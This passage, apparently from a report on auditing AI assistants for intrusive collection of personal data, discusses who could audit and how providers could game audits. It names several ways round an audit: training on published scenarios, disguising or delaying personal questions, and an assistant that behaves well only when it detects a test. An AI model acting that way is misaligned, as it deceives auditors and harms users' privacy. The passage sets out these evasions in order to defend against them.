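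Participants had agreed that the researchers might publish the conversations with identifying details removed, but the researchers decided against it because a career history could identify someone even without a name. This protects the participants, but other researchers can't check how the disclosures were counted. Future trials could partly avoid this problem by having participants mark the private facts in their own transcripts and submit only the totals.

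Donated chat histories show what people told an assistant when they had real problems and no researcher was involved, but they come from a self-selected group and don't record what people withheld. They are most useful for measuring how often assistants ask personal questions in ordinary use, which researchers can then compare with simulation results.

### Who could audit an assistant

Anyone with an account can run simulated users against a public assistant, if its terms allow it. This tests the product as people use it, including any hidden system prompt, but it can't show whether that prompt caused the assistant to ask a particular question or what happened to the answer. Testing only the underlying model is even less informative because it leaves out the system prompt. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test the private system prompts that affect how chatbot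 products behave.

| Auditor | What they could examine | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with ordinary accounts | The assistant's questions and promises | System prompts, training rewards and later uses |
| A platform that hosts other firms' chatbots | System prompts and where each chatbot sends data | What those firms do with the data |
| An independent auditor that the provider hires | Whatever the provider agrees to show | Whatever the agreement leaves out |
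| A regulator | Documents that it has the power to demand | Practices that it doesn't know to ask about |

Zhan and colleagues urge platforms to audit the chatbots they host. OpenAI's store alone had over three million at the time. A platform could search the system prompts for instructions to collect personal information, then test the suspicious chatbots with simulated users. It has less reason to examine its own assistant closely, so someone else should audit it.

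An outside auditor would learn most from system prompts, the definitions of training rewards, and experiments in which the provider compared versions of its assistant. Without records of where users' information goes, the auditor couldn't tell whether a promise of confidentiality was false. The provider could run the auditor's detector on its own servers and share only the totals, so the auditor wouldn't have to read anyone's conversations, but the auditor would need to be able to verify that the provider had run the detector properly.

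A provider could improve its score without treating users any better. It might train its model on the published scenarios, so auditors should keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. It could also describe its product so broadly that every fact seems necessary. An app that offers "complete life guidance" could claim to need a user's income, religion and sexual orientation to answer a question about ibuprofen. Auditors should therefore label each fact as necessary or unnecessary based on what the user asked for, not what the provider says it offers.

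A test that counts question marks would also be easy to evade. An assistant could replace "Are you divorced?" with "Separations can make everything harder", or put three personal questions into one sentence. It could also hold its personal questions until the tenth conversation, after a short test had ended. Auditors should count the facts requested in each message, include indirect invitations, and run some tests over several sessions with memory turned on. A provider could still stop asking and infer the same facts from ordinary remarks, which would need a separate test.

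An assistant that behaves well only when it detects a test would be the hardest to catch. It might recognize simulated users by their new accounts, unusually tidy messages or suspiciously complete life stories. An auditor could check for this by comparing how often the assistant asks unneeded questions in the test and in real conversations about the same tasks. If it rarely asks simulated users about their income but often asks real ones, the test result is weak evidence of how it treats the public.
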